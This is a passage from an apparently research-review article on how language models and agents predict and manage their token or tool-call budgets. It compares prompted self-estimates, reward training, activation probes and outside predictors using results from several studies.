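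BATS, a larger system from the same study, adds a written plan and a check of each proposed answer. After a failed check, the model decides whether to continue or try another approach, based partly on the remaining budget. With up to 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, from 12.6% to 24.6%. But the cost per question rose from about 10 cents to $1.10, mainly because BATS kept making new attempts until the budget ran out.

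### Separating the budget from the extra words

The customer service results raise doubts about why the tracker works. Without it, the agents performed identically with limits of 30 and 50 calls and used fewer than seven on average. The tracker still raised success by four points at the 50-call limit. The advice in the prompt, or simply the additional text, might have helped.

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with a placebo in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*. Their agents repaired short Python programs under an enforced token limit that allowed about two attempts. Some prompts stated the limit, while others had an unrelated sentence of similar length saying that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. In the main test, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, ran four times on each of 136 tasks.

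| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No practical limit | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Limit, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
| Limit, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Limit, stated in the prompt | 57.9% | 609 |

Stating the limit raised success by 4.4 points over saying nothing, and an unrelated sentence raised it by 7.2. The difference between the two sentences was within the margin of error. A running countdown did no better than a neutral line repeated every turn (58.0% versus 58.7%), although this comparison used fewer runs.

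These agents had little opportunity to plan, since each turn produced a complete program and the budget covered only about two turns. An agent with 50 tool calls has more choices to make. It can also count its remaining calls exactly, whereas the number of tokens its next step will take isn't known in advance. For this reason, Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with limits on actions. Liu and colleagues had no placebo, so it is unclear how much of their gain came from the budget information.

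Some models also need training to use a budget display well. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. The agents wrote code to complete everyday tasks in simulated apps. Without further training, Qwen3.5-9B stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs.

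The researchers then trained the agents with reinforcement learning. Agents rewarded only for completing the task made about one app request per turn, whatever their budget of turns. Several other methods withheld the reward or imposed a penalty when agents exceeded their budget, and agents trained this way learned to combine requests when turns were scarce. They made about 1.9 requests per turn with a budget of 10 turns, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. They also completed more tasks within budget, including at budget sizes they hadn't been trained on.

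The harshest rule gave every run that went over budget a score of −1, even if it completed the task. It generally kept the most runs within budget, but agents under this rule completed fewer tasks within budget on average than agents that earned nothing for going over. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made agents hesitant near the limit.

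## Training and outside predictors

A model's forecast can be wrong because the model lacks information about what a task will take, or because it has that information but its forecast doesn't reflect it. Some evidence points to the second cause. As an earlier section described, probes often predict success better than a model's stated confidence does. *How Much is Left?* recovers the remaining length of an answer from activations with a single linear layer. A linear layer does little calculation of its own, so the activations must already hold the information in a usable form.

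Researchers have tried three ways to get better forecasts than a prompt gives. Each needs something that a prompt does not:

| Method | Data needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to state a budget | Problems with checkable answers and sampled solutions to them | The model's weights, which training changes |
| Read activations with a small predictor | Past attempts, with their results or lengths | The internals of the model, or of an open model that stands in for it |
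| Fit a separate predictor to past runs | Records of past runs | None |

### Training a model to state a budget

In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to write a token budget before each solution. They first fine-tuned it on solved mathematics problems labeled with solution lengths, then used reinforcement learning.

A correct answer earned between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong one between −0.5 and 0, depending on how well its length matched the budget. The model lost 0.4 if its budget exceeded the number of tokens the original model had used to solve the same problem. For a correct answer of ℓ tokens and a budget of *b*, the reward before this penalty was

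0.5 + 0.25 · (1 + cos(π · |ℓ − (1 − α)b| / (2αb)))

if ℓ was within a fraction α of the budget, and 0.5 otherwise. The reward peaks at the short end of the permitted range, to discourage padding, but this also rewards inflated budgets. With α at 0.5, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.75 if the model budgeted 1,000 and the full 1 if it budgeted 2,000. The model did learn to inflate its budgets, so the researchers lowered α from 6 to 0.1 during training. At 0.1, the best-paid budget is only 11% above the true length.

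The table compares the finished model with the original and with a version that earned rewards only for correct answers in the right format.

| Problems | Original model | Rewarded for correctness only | SelfBudgeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary word problems | 73.1%, 2,865 tokens | 84.6%, 1,258 tokens | 84.1%, 1,232 tokens |
| MATH500, competition problems of mixed difficulty | 74.9%, 5,327 tokens | 76.3%, 3,123 tokens | 78.5%, 2,327 tokens |
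| AIME 2025, a hard competition | 22.2%, 14,444 tokens | 20.0%, 11,095 tokens | 21.1%, 4,288 tokens |

The 61% saving that the paper highlights is measured against the original model. Compared with the version rewarded for correctness, the budget rewards saved 2% on word problems, 25% on MATH500 and 61% on AIME.

These savings don't show that setting a separate budget for each problem is better than using one budget for all. A closer test is the comparison with L1-Max, a version of the same model trained to obey a stated limit, which was 3,600 tokens for every problem. On AIME, SelfBudgeter used fewer tokens and scored 21.1% against L1-Max's 17.9%, but the gap is about three answers in 90. On the other two sets, SelfBudgeter was more accurate but used more tokens.

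SelfBudgeter sets larger budgets for harder problems, but it never skips a problem, even one it has almost no chance of solving. It also gave shorter responses in subjects outside its training. On graduate-level science questions, it used 72% fewer tokens than the original model, while accuracy fell from 33.0% to 30.7%. A related model with fixed limits used even fewer tokens and scored 34.3%.

### Forecasts that come true because the model obeys them

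Li, Dong and colleagues report that 96% of answers came within 50% of the stated token budget, and 65% came within 20%. Each extra token in the budget was associated with 1.03 extra output tokens on MATH500 and 0.79 on word problems. These results are excellent compared with the prompted forecasts in earlier sections.

However, the model writes its answer with the budget in its context, after training that rewards it for matching the answer's length to the budget. A close match may show only that the model can write to a stated length, as with GPT-4 in the earlier word-count test. Measurements from before and after reinforcement learning help test this. They cover two early versions of the model, one that began with short solutions to elementary problems and one that began with long solutions to hard problems.

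| Results on competition mathematics | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Began with short solutions: within 50% of budget | 41% | 96% |
| Began with short solutions: average length | 3,043 tokens | 780 tokens |
| Began with long solutions: within 50% of budget | 23% | 78% |
| Began with long solutions: average length | 4,001 tokens | 919 tokens |

Before reinforcement learning, both versions had learned to state budgets from examples of real lengths, but most of their budgets were still far off. The match between budgets and answer lengths improved as the answers became about four times shorter, so the model had changed the behavior it was forecasting. The version that began with short solutions had the best match but solved 63% of the problems, compared with 74% for the other version.

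In another test, the researchers set the budget themselves, using values from 50 to 2,000 tokens. Answer length rose roughly linearly with the budget. The budget therefore directly influences answer length, regardless of its source.

For a planner, a model that sets a token budget and keeps to it can be more useful than one that accurately predicts how many tokens it would otherwise have used. The planner could collect budgets for thirty tasks before the model starts solving any of them, then choose which to run. But keeping to a budget doesn't show that the budget was enough to solve the problem. The model still has to foresee how many tokens the problem needs, which can only be tested by checking whether its answers are correct. The planner also can't work out how many tokens the limit saves, because the budget doesn't show how many the model would have used without one.

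### Training a model to skip problems

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a model to skip problems as well. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, sees three mathematics problems at once and must answer them in order under a single enforced token limit. Before each problem, it writes one of four levels: under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, over 512, or too hard to attempt. If it chooses "too hard to attempt", it writes "NA" and moves on.

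The researchers first trained the model on example solutions. They sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones, and labeled each with its actual length level. If every attempt failed, they marked the problem as one to skip. They then used reinforcement learning with a total limit of 1,024 tokens. The model earned a point for a problem only if its solution was correct and the solution's length fell within the predicted level. Skipping earned no points, so it helped only when the saved tokens were useful for a later problem.

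Predicted and actual levels agreed 87% to 92% of the time, but the levels are so broad that high agreement is easy to reach. With 512 tokens shared across three problems, no answer can exceed 512 and at most one can exceed 256, so the lowest level is usually right for any problem the model finishes. Agreement was about the same before reinforcement learning. In one published example, the model first predicted 256 to 512 tokens for a problem. After reinforcement learning, it predicted fewer than 256, wrote a shorter solution and was still correct. The forecast and the behavior changed together, as they did with SelfBudgeter.

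The table gives average scores out of three when the hardest problem came first.

| Version | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| No extra training, own prompted forecasts | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| No extra training, forecasts from an outside model | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Trained on examples, no forecasts | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Examples and reinforcement learning, no forecasts | 1.19 | 0.68 |
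| ROI-Reasoning | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Zhao and colleagues highlight a 417% improvement, from 0.18 to 0.93. Training on examples without forecasts already raised the score to 0.76, so most of that gain doesn't depend on forecasts. ROI-Reasoning scored 0.25 points higher at 512 tokens than the version with both kinds of training but no forecasts, and 0.07 points lower at 1,024. The forecasts seem to help the model adapt to a tighter limit than it trained on.

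The training also made the model better at solving problems. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens made almost no difference to any version, so the budget no longer mattered at that point. ROI-Reasoning still earned 38% of the points, while the untrained model earned 21% to 23%.

The skill carried over to sets of four and five problems without new training. For multiple-choice questions and programming, the researchers trained new versions, so those results don't show that a model trained in one subject can budget in another.

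The study also compares prompted self-estimates with an outside model's forecasts on the same problems. The outside model, Jev, received all three problems and a description of the solver, then assigned the levels. The comparison covered 12 combinations of subject (mathematics, multiple choice or programming), budget and order. Jev's levels led to higher scores in nine, the solver's own levels did in two, and one was a tie. Most differences were small, and the solver's own forecasts used part of its budget. In mathematics, both methods usually scored below the untrained model without forecasts.

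### Predicting a quality curve from activations

Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small neural network on its activations. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as SelfBudgeter, on elementary word problems. They sampled 100 solutions per problem, interrupted each one every 16 tokens up to 256, and forced an answer each time. The share of correct answers at each of the 16 stopping points gave a measured quality curve for the problem, which the network learned to predict from activations produced while the model processed the question.

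The researchers trained a separate network on each of the model's 28 layers. Layers 12 to 17 were the most informative, and predictions from layer 16 had a correlation of 0.74 with the measured values. The correlation was below 0.6 for the first six layers and fell to a similar level for the last eight. A version of the model fine-tuned to predict the curve from the question reached a correlation of only 0.44.

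A simple algorithm then divides the tokens. Every problem starts with 16, and each further block of 16 goes to the problem whose predicted chance of success it would raise most. This continues until the budget runs out or no further block is predicted to help. The method beat an equal split when the average was 16 to about 96 tokens per problem, but fell behind somewhere between 96 and 128. The same algorithm did much better with the measured curves, so errors in the predictions caused the shortfall.

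Brown and colleagues tested a cruder forecast, labeling each problem easy, medium or hard according to how often the model solved it within 256 tokens. They gave each group the budget that suited its average curve. With labels from a fine-tuned version of the model, this method outperformed the activation-based curves at every budget they compared. Its largest gain over an equal split was 7.9 percentage points with the same number of tokens, more than half of what perfect knowledge of the curves would have added. A group average is much steadier than a single problem's predicted curve, where an error can misdirect many tokens.

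The researchers also got labels by prompting o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, with one example of each group. These labels were right 41.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the fine-tuned model. When the researchers used them to divide tokens, accuracy was lower at most budgets, and the gap was largest between 80 and 160 tokens per problem.

The comparison between o4-mini and the fine-tuned model is weaker evidence for training over prompting than it appears. Because 59% of the test problems were medium, always answering "medium" would have beaten o4-mini and come within eight points of the fine-tuned model. The prompt also told o4-mini to choose "hard" whenever it could make a case for it. Finally, o4-mini was judging how difficult the problems were for another model, so the result doesn't show that a model fails to report what its own activations contain.

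The method needs a lot of data, with 100 solutions to each of 7,450 training problems, or 745,000 in total. The experiment's largest budget was also only 256 tokens, far below the nearly 2,900 that the model writes on such problems without a limit, as the SelfBudgeter results show.

### Predicting length from the question

CLEAR, the method that Wan and colleagues built around their threshold-shaped curve, needs no access to the model's internals when it makes a forecast. A small text model with 86 million parameters reads each question and predicts how long the solution will be. It learned this from the lengths of past solutions to two sets of mathematics problems. CLEAR treats the predicted length as the threshold τ, below which tokens achieve nothing. Above it, the value of *t* tokens is

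φ(t) = α · (t − τ) · e^(−β(t − τ))

α sets how fast the value rises at first, and β sets how soon it levels off and declines. The researchers used the same α and β for every question because they judged that predicting them individually would be too unreliable.

This simplification explains why some questions get no tokens. CLEAR's solver finds one minimum gain per token and applies it to every question, so the best number of tokens beyond the threshold is the same for each question, and so is the value they bring. But a question with a higher threshold needs more tokens to reach that value. CLEAR therefore skips every question whose predicted length is above some cutoff and gives each of the others its predicted length plus the same allowance. If the cutoff is 900 tokens and the allowance is 100, a question with a predicted length of 300 gets 400 tokens, one with 700 gets 800, and one with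 1,500 gets none.

The next table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 500 questions of mixed difficulty, by average budget per question. A 30-billion-parameter model produced the prompted estimates.

| How the tokens were divided | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.0% | 12.4% | 17.4% | 21.6% |
| In proportion to prompted estimates | 3.8% | 6.8% | 16.0% | 22.2% |
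| In proportion to predicted lengths | 0.6% | 4.6% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
| Shortest predicted lengths first | 14.2% | 15.6% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
| CLEAR | 14.6% | 16.4% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
| With true lengths known | 19.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 26.0% |

CLEAR's advantage at small budgets comes from skipping questions. When the same predicted lengths only set each question's share of the budget, the result was worse than an equal split, because almost every question got too few tokens to finish. Under that rule, the prompted estimates did better than the trained predictor at the two smaller budgets, though their prompt also told the model its limit, which may have shortened its answers. The large gap between CLEAR and the prompted estimates therefore doesn't show that the trained predictor forecasts better.

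The curve also added little. Allocating compute to the questions with the shortest predicted lengths first, until the budget ran out, came within a point of CLEAR at every budget. The same rule could use prompted estimates, though Wan and colleagues did not test this.

CLEAR closed 73% of the gap between an equal split and perfect knowledge at 256 tokens per question, but only 23% at 1,024. It helped a 30-billion-parameter model less, raising its accuracy at 1,024 tokens from 16.4% to 18.8%, while perfect knowledge would have given 28.8%.

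The predictor worked on mathematics sets outside its training data, but for programming the researchers retrained it on solution lengths from HumanEval and MBPP. They reported gains of more than six points on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are versions of those sets with stricter tests, so the predictor may have been trained on solution lengths for the problems it was tested on. On BigCodeBench, a separate set, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 19.8%.

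### Predicting one model from another

If the information about length in a model's activations mostly reflects the question, another model's activations should also predict length. Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model that reads each question without generating text. Linear probes on its activations predicted the success and output length of larger reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A router then used both predictions to choose which model should answer.

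The forecasts worked because length depended mostly on the problem. Differences between problems accounted for 71% to 99% of the variation in length on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from differences between repeated attempts at the same problem. Questions that drew long answers from one model usually drew long answers from the others. On the programming set LiveCodeBench, the probes explained 71% to 75% of the variation, out of a possible 98% or 99%. They did worst on general knowledge questions, where they explained 26% of the variation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, out of a possible 92%.

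Milios and Pal compared their length forecasts with a baseline that assumes each model always writes its median number of tokens. At the same accuracy, the forecasts saved 9% to 33% of the cost on eight of nine sets, where perfect knowledge would have saved 29% to 61%. On the ninth, BigCodeBench, they saved almost nothing, and even perfect knowledge would have saved only 10%. The savings came from choosing between cheap and expensive models, so a planner with only one model can't save money this way.

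This method needs less data than the others. With only 20 labeled problems, it kept 51% to 81% of its full savings on the five sets tested. The researchers also applied trained probes to seven new sets without any labels. The savings held up well on four, at 14% to 32%, but were close to zero on a set of competition mathematics and became a 3% loss on a varied set of reasoning puzzles.

The experiment shows that much of the information useful for predicting the larger models is available to a small model with no access to them. It can't show whether an outside predictor does better than the larger models do at predicting themselves, because it didn't collect their own forecasts.

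### Self-estimates and predictors on the same agent tasks

Ouyang and colleagues made that comparison for agents. They tested the self-prediction method of Bai and colleagues against TokenCast, a predictor they built from decision trees fitted to records of past runs. They also adapted an activation-reading method from *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026). The table gives average errors in tokens on software repairs. Predictions made before a run starts are for its total tokens, and those made after each call are for the tokens remaining.

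| Forecast | GPT-5.4, before the start | GPT-5.4, after each call | Qwen3.8-27B, before the start | Qwen3.8-27B, after each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 152,000 | 126,000 | 221,000 | 173,000 |
| From activations | 161,000 | 117,000 | 209,000 | 171,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 | 192,000 | 124,000 |

Predicting from activations was little better than asking the agent, and slightly worse for GPT-5.4 before the run started. GPT-5.4's internals are closed, so the researchers used another model's activations. For Qwen3.8-27B they used the agent's own, but the error was only 5% lower than asking the agent before the run and 1% lower during it. Activations recorded before an agent acts can't reflect what its tools will return.

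Once the agent had started working, TokenCast's error for GPT-5.4 was 37% lower than that of the agent's own forecasts. The most useful signals at that stage were the size of the last input, the number of items left in the agent's plan, and the number of calls without progress. The agent can see most of this too, so its larger error here seems to come from how it uses the evidence.

The predictor's ranges were more reliable partly because they were wider. Its 90% ranges before a task started averaged 753,000 tokens wide, about twice the width of the agents' ranges. The predictor still scored twice as well under a scoring rule that penalizes both width and misses.

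Ouyang and colleagues also replayed recorded GPT-5.4 runs and used the forecasts to decide when to stop. This used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed limit while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end, though the replay didn't measure whether those runs had solved their tasks. The forecasts needed only about 33 milliseconds of computing per run and no calls to a language model.

Without retraining, the predictor lost its advantage on a new kind of assistant task. Its error was 31% higher than the agent's own for the next call and 47% higher for the rest of the run. After it learned from 20 tasks of the new kind, its errors were 18% and 15% lower than the agent's. A planner with no records of similar work would therefore do better to use the agent's estimates at first and switch to a predictor after a few dozen completed runs.
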